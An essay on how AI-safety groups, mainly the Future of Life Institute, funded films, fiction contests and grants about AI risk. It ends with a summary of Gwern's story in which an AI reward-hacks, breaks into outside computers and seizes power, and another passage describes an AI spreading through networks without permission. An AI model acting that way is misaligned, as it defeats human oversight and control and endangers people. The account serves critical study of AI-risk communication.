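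*FLI December 2021 Newsletter* (Jones, 2021) reported that the film had received more than 10 million views across YouTube, Facebook and Twitter within three weeks, and Jones thought it was well placed to influence the delegates. The newsletter also reported that government experts meeting in Geneva earlier that month had failed to reach any consensus. Russell later considered the whole 2021 round a failure.

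### "Artificial Escalation"

In July 2023 FLI released a film about nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send their orders. It is set in 2032, when the United States and China are still rivals and both have built AI into these systems to give commanders better intelligence and more time to decide.

The Future of Life Institute's newsletter, *Hollywood Talks AI*, lists five causes of the catastrophe that follows. An arms race pushes each country to adopt the technology, and each builds it too deeply into functions where a mistake could be fatal. People then hand over too much control. When a crisis begins, they can't tell what is real and what is fake. Finally, the conflict escalates by accident, even if neither side's AI is trying to start a war. It escalates at machine speed, so commanders lose the time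 the technology was supposed to give them.

The film's policy demand is to keep AI out of these systems entirely. A narrower version already had official support. In February 2023, at a conference on military AI in The Hague, Russell attended a session on whether to let an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. He said in Zeta Alpha's *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived* that speakers from peace organizations called this a bad idea, and that the United States had announced the same day that its official policy was not to allow it. But a rule about the launch decision doesn't remove the danger in the film, because a president with sole authority to launch could still act on a false warning from an AI system.

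Excluding AI completely would also have drawbacks. Russell has said that AI could help detect surprise attacks, which is one of the jobs these systems do. A government might reasonably want AI for early warning and still refuse to let it recommend a strike. FLI's demand is easier to convey in a short film, but it would rule out both uses.

Scharre, who had harshly criticized *Slaughterbots*, takes the mechanism in *Artificial Escalation* seriously. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he compared it to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and prices collapse before people can intervene. He wondered whether militaries could accidentally start a "flash war" in the same way. A stock exchange can suspend trading, but no comparable authority can halt fighting between rival militaries.

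Scharre has also worried about false alarms. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false, partly on instinct and partly because the supposed attack made little sense. An AI system trained on limited data might not have recognized the error. Scharre added a danger missing from FLI's list of causes. If AI surveillance seemed able to find hidden missiles and submarines, a country might fear a disarming first strike and build more weapons, even if the surveillance didn't work. His remarks support the film's general warning but don't show how likely its version of 2032 is.

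### Attention and its limits

*Slaughterbots* succeeded most clearly in the press. *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) lists coverage by CNN, Fox News, The Guardian and The Washington Post, among others. At least some of the coverage was careful, since CNN told its readers that such atrocities were not yet possible. Russell noticed that stills from the film gradually began to replace pictures of Terminators in articles about autonomous weapons. Javorsky wanted this change, and FLI may have helped bring it about on this narrower subject, although the evidence is one campaigner's impression rather than a count.

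The film was also realistic enough that many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the executive's presentation was real. In Geneva, however, the Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners, who wanted a ban, had earlier given a similar estimate of 20 to 30 years.

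The title *Slaughterbots* outlasted the news coverage of the film. Russell and the production team had considered 10 or 15 names, partly because American officials disliked the word "drone" for weapons without pilots. By 2020 Andrew Yang was using "slaughterbots" in his US presidential campaign. In the comments on Slashdot's *Andrew Yang Warns Against 'Slaughterbots' and Urges Global Ban on Autonomous Weaponry*, one reader called the film propaganda and another feared that the name would make armies want the weapons more. Hollywood, Health & Society named a panel after the film, and Kallenborn used the phrase "slaughterbots-style weapon" in his essay for West Point. FLI still uses the word, as in its 2025 video *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*.

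An effect on policy is much harder to find. The 2017 meeting ended with an agreement to keep talking, which Russell called a small victory. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, spoke in favor of a ban that week. The film may have appealed to its members, but they had their own reasons to oppose weapons that richer armies would get first. By 2022 Russell counted 30 countries in favor of a treaty, and a poll in 28 countries had found 61% of adults opposed to autonomous weapons. The main obstacle was a few powerful governments, which could block a treaty even if the film persuaded everyone else, because the CCW requires consensus.

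Russell came to think that arguing more energetically would not help. In late 2019 he joined a small meeting at Tegmark's house, where supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons looked for a compromise. One idea was to ban only weapons below a certain size and explosive payload. An 1868 declaration banning exploding ammunition under 400 grams was a precedent. The rule would have prohibited the drones in *Slaughterbots* but allowed the major powers to keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell considered it better than nothing, but disliked the implication that machines may decide whom to kill as long as they are large.

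The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called in 2023 for a binding agreement by 2026. The CCW's review conference in November 2026 did not agree to negotiate one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the final text changed on the last night. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still said "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions, but it no longer promised that the result would be binding. Russia objected to both terms. By half past three, the countries had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead, and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

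News reports differed on which countries were to blame. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also named the United States. Tegmark, speaking for FLI, called the result "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Some supporters now want to leave the CCW for a forum where no single country has a veto. Russell had expected the issue to move to the UN General Assembly for that reason.

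Despite the failure, the films may have helped build the majority that wanted negotiations, or kept some countries from losing interest in the subject. But ministries had also heard from the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and thousands of scientists, and had watched drones transform the war in Ukraine, so the films' effect can't be isolated. In December 2017, as Slaughterbots was spreading online, Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even. The 128 countries in the talks have now given themselves until 2028.

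## Contests for stories about hopeful AI futures

In January 2022, about a month after releasing its second *Slaughterbots* film, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened a contest for stories in which AI turns out well. Entrants had to imagine a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people can. FLI influenced the entries mainly through the contest's rules, since it did not write or edit them.

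FLI said it wanted to get people thinking about the future in more positive terms, find ideas for its policy work, meet collaborators from outside its usual network and improve its own messaging. Finding policy ideas this way had a precedent, since several of FLI's policy projects had begun at a worldbuilding event in 2019. FLI wanted to improve its messaging because it worried that vivid pictures of disaster make people oppose a technology outright, however unlikely the disaster is. It also considered asking screenwriters to turn the winning worlds into films.

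### The rules of the Worldbuilding Contest

To explain worldbuilding in the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest*, Aguirre gave the example of Star Wars, where the Force exists and ships easily travel faster than light. FLI's entrants had less freedom than George Lucas, because they had to accept these assumptions:

- The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years.
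- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- Countries have avoided large wars, and no other disaster has struck the whole world.
- Life in 2045 is not dystopian, and its prospects are good.

Each team submitted a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for every year. It also wrote two short stories about a day in someone's life, made a piece of art, music or video, and answered 13 questions, mostly in 250 words or fewer. For the first question, teams had to explain how the world had kept AGI safe. For others, they had to explain how it had avoided an arms race, how long the richest and poorest people lived, and which human rights had become worse protected since 2022. Most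 science fiction writers can ignore such questions, and the one about rights made it hard to present a future without any drawbacks.

According to the *Worldbuilding competition* page of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), 144 teams entered, with 352 people from 44 countries. FLI chose 20 finalists and gave the public a month to comment on them. The first prize was $20,000, the two second prizes were $10,000 each, and lower prizes were $1,000 or $2,000. FLI advertised more than $100,000 in prizes, but those listed in its launch post add up to $70,000 at most.

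People who worry about AI risk objected to the contest's assumptions almost immediately in the comments on the Future of Life Institute's launch post. Several expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a couple of years, so they found it implausible that the same three powers would still be balancing each other in 2045. One of the contest's designers replied that a fast transition was not guaranteed, and that they wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting".

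Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, raised a more serious problem. Entrants who had to reach a happy ending would "fiddle with the knobs", he wrote, by giving convenient values to things nobody controls, such as how hard it is to make an AI pursue the right goals. He asked readers to imagine a similar contest about COVID in January 2020. Writers would have made the virus less infectious and masks more effective. A government that based its plans on their stories might then have chosen lockdowns strict enough to hurt people but too weak to stop the virus. Kokotajlo suggested telling entrants to start from a realistic world and improve it through actions, however difficult.

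FLI's representative agreed that a good outcome was more interesting when it came from human effort than from luck, and promised to consider changing the rules. The contest page still lists the original assumptions.

Jackson Wagner, who defended the contest in that discussion, later entered it and became a finalist. In the world he imagined, prediction markets and other new ways of making decisions help governments manage AI wisely. He admitted that he had made their adoption look effortless when it was actually unlikely. He was also surprised by how gloomy many of the other entries were about climate change and giant corporations. Yet many entrants did not seem to realize that making AI safe was difficult.

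### Whether the winning worlds explain how AI became safe

Mako Yass, a programmer and self-described "stray philosopher-designer" from Auckland, won first prize with a world called "To Light". He entered because he thought he saw flaws in other people's argument that nobody could satisfy the rules. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast episode about his world, he explained how its people survive the arrival of AGI.

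First, researchers learn to find and decode the knowledge stored inside an AI system, bypassing the part that talks to people. They can then question the system without it detecting that they are doing so. Suppose they discover, shortly before a company releases a new system, that the system predicts human extinction within 50 years of its release. Yass hopes that such a result would frighten governments into forming a global alliance. The alliance brings the best human thinkers together in secure virtual spaces, where they build a safe AGI.

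The political part of this story meets Kokotajlo's standard fairly well. Governments cooperate because they have seen alarming evidence, which people had to do difficult work to produce. The technical part depends much more on assumption. Yass said that decoding an AI's knowledge might prove very difficult if developers kept building on large language models, which learn to lie before they learn to care about the truth, and developers have kept building on them. A frightening answer would also show only that one system was dangerous, not how to build a safe one, and a reassuring answer could come from a system that had learned to hide its expectations. The alliance solves these problems, but the account doesn't explain how.

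When asked what would make companies look for bad news about their own products, Yass also said he wasn't sure, though he thought vast public funding would be nice. He hoped that virtual reality would weaken rivalries by making it as easy to meet people from another organization as from one's own. In his world, the average user spends almost 90% of waking hours in virtual reality by 2037. "To Light" explains how people might come to take the danger seriously, but assumes that they then succeed.

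The other winners relied on different kinds of assumptions. One of the joint second-place entries, by a team from two Cambridge research centers, describes a world run by a network of AI systems called Cores. *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a summary by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, attributes the Cores' safety partly to a new United Nations agency that checks whether the main system respects values from many cultures. But an AI system created the agency after the Cores arrived, so the agency can't explain why the first Cores were safe. The summary attributes their safety to a large increase in funding for safety research in the late 2020s. More money might well help, but the summary doesn't say what the researchers discovered.

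Namgyal and Hanschke's third-place team imagined AGI so expensive that only a few companies could own it, which made international regulation easier. In *AI Worldbuilding Contest*, they wrote that the team had to add a disclaimer because people could still misuse the technology. The price of AGI is one of Kokotajlo's variables, and an entrant can set it with a single sentence. Another entrant, dw2 (2022), in *Timeline to 2045*, credited the story's good outcome to a huge global safety project based on principles first published in a real book in 2021.

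None of the teams could fairly be expected to solve in 250 words, the limit FLI set, a problem that researchers have not solved in far longer papers. The question still had some value because each team had to choose a weak point that readers could inspect. FLI could also compare many proposals for institutions with little effort. It attached a notice to the podcast saying that it did not endorse the ideas.

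Yass also needed a conflict for his characters in a world where AI has solved most problems. He chose a medicine called Brightmoss, a living substance that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. Some people distrust it and refuse to take it. Everyone else wants to save them but has no right to force them, even though each refusal may lead to a death that nobody else has to suffer. Yass worried that focusing on this conflict made the very small group of people who refuse look larger than it was.

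### Blue Sky and a murder in utopia

In 2022, the program Hollywood, Health & Society ran the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest with FLI, the Writers Guild of America East (a union) and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which funds health projects. The program asked for a pilot episode set between 2045 and 2100, in a future where people would want to live. Television writers need conflict in every episode, so the program promised them in its call for entries that a good future would still contain plenty of drama and comedy. It also referred writers to the finalists in FLI's earlier worldbuilding contest for inspiration.

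Every script had to cover race, climate, peace and beneficial AI, and show how the world had reached this state. That is a lot to ask of a 30- or 60-minute pilot, which already has to introduce its characters and give people a reason to watch a second episode. The choice of themes reflects a partnership between organizations with different interests. FLI cared most about AI, but a writer could satisfy the rules with a story mainly about farming or race, as long as AI did something useful in it.

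The organizers received nearly 100 scripts. Experienced television writers and producers first judged them on quality and on the required themes, and experts on those themes then scored the remaining scripts. Hollywood, Health & Society (2022) announced five finalists that October, among them a political thriller, a half-hour comedy-drama and a "solar punk" story. Each finalist received $7,500, a mentor and expert advice on revising the script. The writers could still change any part of their scripts when they received this advice, whereas a researcher who joins a studio film late can usually change only small details.

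Oriana Schwindt won the $20,000 grand prize for *Merryville*, a murder mystery set in a small Pennsylvania town that has been a model of peace and prosperity for 50 years. Including the fellowship, she received $27,500. Schwindt, a journalist and podcast host, called herself an "inveterate doomer" who normally wrote dystopias, and said she had wanted to challenge herself. Her mentor was Neal Baer, a producer and showrunner who had worked on *ER* and *Designated Survivor*. She told Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) that his suggestions had been crucial.

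The murder solves several of the contest's problems at once. One more killing changes little in an ordinary crime series, but in Merryville it threatens the belief that the town has left violence behind, so residents have something to lose even if they are in no danger. An investigator also has a natural reason to ask how the town works, who benefits and what people are hiding, which can give viewers the required history without a lecture. The town's institutions can still be good if the murderer's motive is jealousy or greed.

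Almost any writer of hopeful fiction can use this method, because a utopia can remove poverty and war without removing grief, ambition or bad marriages. Schwindt enjoyed solving society's problems and then introducing "an entirely new set of them". But a human murderer also lets the writer avoid the hardest question about AI, which is how to keep it safe. The prize announcement praises the town's success and the detective plot but doesn't explain what AI does in *Merryville* or why it is safe. The Blue Sky rules required Schwindt to show AI being useful, whereas FLI's worldbuilders had to explain how people had kept it under control.

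### What FLI and Foresight did next

FLI turned eight of the contest's worlds into a podcast series, Imagine A World, in which Guillaume Riesen interviews their creators. Forum members were discussing it by October 2023, according to the links below Wagner's post *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. The series gave the creators time to explain ideas that the word limits had left little room for, but it may have reached few people. The "To Light" episode had 78 plays on the podcast site Zencastr after two years, though it was also available elsewhere, so its total audience was probably larger.

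In August 2025, FLI released Tomorrow's AI, an interactive website with 13 scenarios in which advanced AI changes the world for better or worse. The scenarios no longer had to end happily, which reduced the pressure to choose convenient facts. Readers decide which paths they prefer, and they can compare a good future with a bad one and ask which decisions made the difference.

The Future of Life Institute also lists among its projects on positive futures a worldbuilding course by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology. In the course, which dates from February 2025, students design a world in 2035 and practice backcasting, or working backward from a desired future to the steps that would lead there. A date only ten years away leaves less room for a lucky invention than FLI's original 23 years. Foresight's AI Pathways project, from August 2025,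 describes two such futures. In one, people build powerful AI tools that they can control and that do not replace them. In the other, many groups develop technology in a decentralized way and prioritize defense. In 2026 Foresight also offered $10,000 in its own challenge.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his group, the AI Futures Project, released a hopeful scenario called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a wish list and a road map, not a prediction. Plan A begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier and much darker scenario, and describes the best course of action the group could devise. This is roughly what Kokotajlo had asked FLI's contestants to do four years earlier. Starting from a forecast it had already published made it harder for the group to choose facts to suit a hopeful ending.

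### Universities and companies as patrons

In 2018, Arizona State University and New America had tried to widen the range of AI stories without requiring optimism. Their AI Policy Futures project planned to classify AI in existing science fiction, hold a workshop for writers and experts, and produce new stories and essays. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation supported the launch, and the novelists Cory Doctorow, Madeline Ashby and Malka Older joined the advisory board. In Arizona State University's *Center for Science and the Imagination and Open Technology Institute launch*, co-director Kevin Bankston said he wanted stories about both "the dark futures that we want to avoid" and better ones. The university's center promotes "thoughtful optimism" and Bankston's institute works on technology policy, so both had an interest in fiction that would improve debates about regulation, though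 neither was selling an AI product.

Google, which sells AI, commissions short films about people and AI through its AI on Screen program with Range Media Partners, a talent management and production company. Google wrote of exploring emotional and ethical dilemmas, but Sean Douglas, who wrote one of the first two films, told the Los Angeles Times that Google was looking for stories that were "not doomsday tales about AI", according to Film Stories' *Google launches 'AI on screen' initiative*. His film, *Sweetwater*, stars his father, Michael Keaton, as a man who finds a hologram of his dead mother, a celebrity. The other, *Lucid*, is about a couple who try a device for sharing dreams.

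Google hoped to develop some of the shorts into features. Range has an interest in this because it represents the writers of both films. Google could also gain customers among filmmakers. Google's *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute* lists AI on Screen alongside Flow, the company's AI tool for making films. A gentle film about a hologram may still be good, but a writer who wants Google's money has little reason to propose a film where an AI company makes a fatal mistake.

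The largest prize for optimistic science fiction in 2026, the Future Vision XPRIZE, also involved Google and Range. It offered $3.5 million for trailers or short films of up to three minutes that showed a hopeful future with technology. Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, was tired of films like *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*, and challenged a reporter to name "one positive movie about technology" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers who portray AI*). He named *Star Trek* as his model, a series that has led to more than a dozen films.

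Most of the other backers also had reasons to want the public to feel better about technology. Salesforce, the presenting sponsor, sells business software with AI features and owns Slack, where the contest's online community met. XPRIZE (2026) also thanked ARK Invest, an investment firm whose chief executive, Cathie Wood, spoke at the final event. A Google vice president and a Salesforce executive served as judges. Google mentioned Flow in its call for entries, though filmmakers could also use live action or ordinary animation.

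The contest attracted more than 2,500 entries, many times more than FLI's. In an update to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, the foundation acknowledged complaints about the judging and the content of some videos. It had previously left the judging to others, but it removed some videos from its YouTube playlist and promised to take an active part in the final rounds.

In September the judges gave the grand prize to *The Gifted*, an AI-made trailer by a filmmaker who uses the name Jeff Synthesized. Mega (2026) reported in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* that the $2.5 million for a feature film is an equity investment, whereas FLI gave its winners cash. Jeff Synthesized also received $100,000 to develop the screenplay and $50,000 for winning the audience vote.

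*The Gifted* is about an 11-year-old boy who tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, her voice and her diary. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), the AI he creates unexpectedly spreads through the town's networks and quietly cares for everyone who lives there. The boy's grief gives the story an emotional center that many AI films lack. But safety researchers fear systems that spread through networks without anyone's permission, and the story is hopeful only because this one is kind. The characters in *Writing Doom* would have treated the same event as the start of a catastrophe. FLI's rules would have given Jeff Synthesized 250 words to explain why the AI's spread didn't lead to one.

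## Prizes and grants for cautionary stories about superintelligence

In May 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched Superintelligence Imagined, a contest for creative work explaining how advanced AI might turn out badly. Two years earlier, it had held a contest for hopeful worlds. The new assignment favored cautionary stories, although FLI also accepted posters, websites and plain explanation. FLI wanted to educate the public about the risks of superintelligence, according to its *Illustrating Superintelligence* (2024). Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, called art and creative approaches "powerful tools for education" in a statement quoted by FAD Magazine.

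### The message and the rules

Every entry had to help its audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" The Future of Life Institute supplied much of the answer in its brief, telling entrants that if people create agents more capable than humans in every way, "humanity should expect to lose control by ...". It also told them that extinction was a possible result and that AI researchers saw a 10% chance of such a system by 2027. Entrants could choose the medium, characters and audience, but a story in which superintelligence proved harmless would have been unlikely to win.

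The judges scored entries on three criteria:

- **Conveying the risks.** FLI considered this the most important criterion and warned that entries weak on it were very unlikely to succeed.
- **Scientific accuracy and plausibility.** Entries had to be consistent with the science of AI or describe something that could plausibly happen.
- **Accessibility and portability.** FLI gave credit for work that could reach many audiences without losing its effect.

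FLI defended the second criterion partly by arguing that an unrealistic picture was unlikely to make an audience take the issue seriously. None of the criteria covered artistic quality, though the judges often praised it in their comments.

The suggested reading consisted of 11 works. Three introduced superintelligence, among them Bostrom's book, and five covered its risks and how to reduce them. The last three gave arguments against the worry: an essay by Katja Grace, a list by David Krueger of reasons people might dismiss the case, and *Don't Fear the Terminator* by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said entrants might want to address these arguments because their audience could be skeptical "even if you agree with our view". FLI was fair to include them, but it presented them as objections to answer rather than reasons for entrants to change their minds.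 Suzy Shepherd's "Writing Doom" treats its skeptics similarly.

Entrants kept the copyright in their work but gave FLI a permanent, worldwide license to host and distribute it for free. Entries had to remain unpublished until the results were announced. Anything FLI featured on its website had to be free to visitors, although creators who wanted to sell the full version could offer a free demo there. These terms make little difference to a YouTuber but are more awkward for a novelist or filmmaker who hopes to sell exclusive rights. Such entrants would do better under terms like those of the Natural Resources Defense Council's climate fellowships.

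### What won

FLI received more than 180 entries. It had planned to give five prizes of $10,000, but it liked "Writing Doom" so much that it added a $20,000 grand prize, bringing the total to $70,000 for six winners. Seven runners-up received a permanent place on the website but no money. The prize fund came to less than $400 per entry, and entrants had to finish their work before they knew whether they would be paid. A contest therefore gets a sponsor many finished works cheaply, but it favors people who can afford to work unpaid.

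Three of the six winners tell stories: "Writing Doom", Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, and *Zara Mars*, a graphic novel set in 2052. The captain in *Zara Mars* discusses superintelligence with her ship's AI during a nine-month voyage home from Mars, and a discussion guide helps teachers use the book in class. A fourth winner, a set of six magazine covers from the future, uses fictional news to present real research. The other two are explanatory videos, one featuring Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and the other using LEGO animation and skits.

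The runners-up were four videos, two games and a short story. One of the videos, an animated introduction to existential risk, lasted an hour and 20 minutes, and a judge struggled to stay engaged. Another judge thought a 34-minute video could be cut by more than half without losing much substance. The Bengio interview would have worked better as a series of short clips, according to one comment. The judges were reviewing educational material, so a slow story that needed its full length would have been at a disadvantage, although the 27-minute "Writing Doom" won. They were more relaxed about accuracy in fiction. One excused some sensationalism in *Zara Mars* because readers expect it from a comic book.

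Without the contest, at least one of these works would probably not exist in its present form. Dr Waku, the YouTuber who interviewed Bengio, wrote that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition. This is a prizewinner's opinion about an interview, so it is weak evidence of whether prizes produce fiction.

FLI also publicized the results, promising to feature one winner in each edition of its newsletter, which then had more than 43,000 subscribers. But FLI's brief had asked for work that might reach people who had never encountered these ideas, and most subscribers to a newsletter about AI risk already have. To reach new people, the winners still depended on their own channels or on luck.

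### A contest about one essay

FLI specified the message more closely in its 2025 contest, which required entrants to explore the ideas in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's essay arguing against developing AGI and superintelligence. The contest rules on the essay's website recommended setting aside two to three hours to read it first. Aguirre and his colleagues judged the entries.

FLI added creative execution to the criteria this time, but it limited entries to 20 minutes or about 3,500 words, which "Writing Doom" would have exceeded. Entrants had to rate their use of AI from 0 (not even a spellchecker) to 10 (entirely AI-generated). They could also submit a plan for reaching a particular audience, which counted toward their score and might earn them $500 or more to carry it out. Although $500 pays for little publicity, this helped address a weakness of the first contest.

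FLI listed a dozen kinds of entry it would welcome. Only one was explicitly a fictional story, a hopeful one in which a person in 2050 looks back on how humanity came to flourish. The rest ranged from a comic-book version of the essay to a platform for a new political party.

The Future of Life Institute received more than 300 entries and awarded over $100,000 to 24 winners, according to its *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). The five grand prizes, worth $10,000 each, went to three games, an animated explainer and a short story. The story, "The Button" by Vaibhav Jain, follows a researcher at a leading AI company who is helping to win the race to AGI and is terrified of succeeding. The Hollywood script *Alignment* has a similar subject.

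### Grants and how little of the money is for fiction

A grant can pay a creator before the work is finished, which removes the main drawback of a contest. The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator works this way, but its terms suit a weekly video channel much better than a novelist who spends two years on one book. The institute favors applicants who already have a following, and is especially interested in those who would cover AI safety regularly.

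The accelerator does not exclude fiction, which would suit its interest in loss-of-control scenarios. Some video makers are moving toward stories anyway. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, has turned from industry news to narrative videos, some of which show ways a superhuman AI might take over. He said stories about AI disaster appeal to "the most primal caveman emotion", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

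By spring 2026 the accelerator had funded 30 projects, and FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month on it, more each month than Superintelligence Imagined paid out in total. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, also pays for videos on online creators' established channels.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) larger grants for public engagement go mostly to organizers. Its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* offered up to $5 million in total, probably in grants of $100,000 to $500,000. Applicants needed a nonprofit institution or sponsor to receive the money for them. FLI could fund a project for up to three years but committed only the first year's money at the start, and later payments depended on progress.

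FLI lists 14 funded projects and describes none of them as fiction. They include work with trade unions in Germany and Greece, a campaign for parents and an effort to involve Buddhists in AI safety. The closest to the arts is a summit on AI's effect on the creative economy, which concerns artists' livelihoods more than the stories they tell. A filmmaker could have applied under public education, but FLI preferred experienced organizers, clear timelines and measurable results. A screenwriter would find it hard to promise measurable results before the film had an audience.

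In autumn 2026, FLI's podcast featured two films, Tom Cozens's short about the AI race and Michael Patrick Clarkson's *Delisted*. It is unclear who paid for them, because FLI's episode pages list no backer for either. Without a credit or grant record, neither can be counted among the films that AI safety groups have paid for.

### Proposals for a fiction challenge and a blockbuster

Others in the field have proposed funding fiction directly. In January 2025, *Why AI Safety Needs More Science Fiction* (Jovellanos, 2025) proposed an AI Safety Fiction Challenge. Jovellanos wrote the proposal for a course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, and it was among the top submissions. FLI wants art to educate the public, but Jovellanos also expected it to help researchers. She argued that writing a story about an AI system forces the author to consider messy human consequences that might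 never come up in a code review or a mathematical proof. She also thought that solutions to alignment problems might appear first in science fiction.

Her first argument is the better one. A researcher who has to decide what people at an AI company do on a given day may notice a gap in a plan, even if the story is never published. If so, a challenge could be useful with very few readers, and a funder could judge it by what the writers learned. The evidence for the second argument is weaker. Jovellanos cited Arthur C. Clarke's early description of communication satellites, but Clarke published it in a technical article, not in a story. Her other examples, such as HAL in *2001*, show that fiction can illustrate a problem before researchers have named it, but not that fiction can help solve it.

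Some forum contributors want a much more expensive project, a feature film about misalignment. One argued that the usual outreach is too insular and theoretical, and that a film ending in the slow destruction of humanity might be the only way to change public opinion. But this advocate was unsure that funding the film would be wise, and could not pay for it alone.

Several of the replies suggested a plot. In one, a narrator outside the universe keeps returning to an ordinary man's life to find the decision that would have saved everyone. The man studies alignment, joins an AI company or protests, and each time the world ends. The story closes during a negotiation between governments, before anyone knows whether they will agree. This is a clever way to keep suspense in a story with an unbeatable opponent, because the audience can watch humanity lose repeatedly and still wonder about the next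 attempt.

Other replies were about money. One person, who had heard that the whole alignment field spends about $150 million a year, doubted that anyone in it could afford a blockbuster. Another pointed out that Hollywood already had at least two films about misaligned AI in production, including *Alignment*. On this view, the film industry is the obvious source of money for an AI film, and campaigners would do better to write treatments and talk to anyone they know in the industry.

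### What the prizes could pay for

The second reply looks sensible once the sums are side by side.

| What the money pays for | Amount | Equivalent in $10,000 FLI prizes |
|---|---|---|
| A short-documentary grant from the Mycoskie–UC Berkeley fellowship | $10,000 | 1 |
| NRDC's fellowship for revising a climate script | $20,000 | 2 |
| All prizes in Superintelligence Imagined | $70,000 | 7 |
| The XPRIZE investment in a feature version of *The Gifted* | $2.5 million | 250 |
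| The script of *Alignment* (reported price) | $3 million | 300 |
| The film *Artificial* | $40 million | 4,000 |

An FLI prize is a reasonable contribution to the cost of a short film. The fellowship in the first row offers up to five grants of the same size to filmmakers anywhere in the world, according to Indie Shorts Mag's *UC Berkeley extends short-documentary grant deadline to 13 October* (2026). The money would go less far in fiction than in documentaries because fiction needs actors and sets, but a film with five characters in one room keeps those costs low. The timing is a bigger problem, because a prize, unlike a grant, arrives only after the filmmaker has found the money for a camera and crew.

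An hour of American television drama usually costs millions of dollars, so even the money for FLI's larger contest would not have covered one episode. The film *Artificial* cost $40 million, according to Bogen, which is nearly as much as FLI spent in all of 2025.

A feature can earn its cost back, so a funder could invest in one instead of giving the money away, as the backers of the Future Vision XPRIZE are doing with *The Gifted*. FLI could also spend much less by paying for scripts. For the price of *Artificial*, it could pay 2,000 writers what NRDC pays each of its fellows, though most of their scripts would probably never reach the screen. Paying for a whole production would not remove that risk. Amazon MGM shelved *Artificial*, which reached New York only after Neon took it on.

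## Novels and games from the AI safety community

Writers who already understand misalignment don't need an adviser or a contest brief, and they can publish without persuading a studio. The work may require little more than their time. People who worry about AI can often program too, so some have built games. Unlike advisers, these writers and game developers control every word and rule, but they have to find their own audience.

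### Gwern's story about a machine that thinks it may be Clippy

In Gwern's story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, an AI takes over within days using techniques that machine-learning researchers already knew in 2022. Gwern first posted the story as a reply in a discussion thread. It is free on Gwern's website, along with an annotated version and an audio recording.

A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine experiment and goes out to the bars. The experiment trains a program called HQU on an enormous variety of tasks and scores it on each one. Overnight, HQU develops a concept of itself. It then reads an old web page about Clippy, an AI named after the paperclip-shaped assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office. Clippy behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power, and HQU notices that Clippy's situation matches its own.

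The plot depends on HQU's calculation of whether to act like Clippy. HQU puts the chance that it is Clippy at about 0.001%, or one in 100,000, but Clippy could seize the computers that hold its score and set the score as high as it liked. At those odds, acting like Clippy is worthwhile if the payoff is more than 100,000 times the usual one, and a score that HQU sets for itself can easily be that large. HQU therefore begins to favor slightly Clippy-like choices, such as learning to hack. It takes these choices as further evidence that it is Clippy and raises its estimate to 0.1%, which makes the next such choice more likely. Once it has broken into an outside computer, HQU has almost no doubt that it is Clippy.

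AI safety researchers call the first half of this reasoning reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the system's makers did not intend. HQU knows what its makers intended but "just doesn't care". The machine in *Writing Doom* has the same attitude, though Gwern also shows how training might produce this attitude.

The story also includes a safer AI, LevAIthan, a much larger system built by a government laboratory, whose reasoning people can read and audit at every step. It detects the attack and tells its overseers to push the big red button. They have no authority to do so, so they rerun the slow analysis in case of a false alarm, and Clippy destroys LevAIthan before they finish. The episode gives the plot a contest and also serves as a serious argument that human checks cause delays, which a rival without such checks can exploit.

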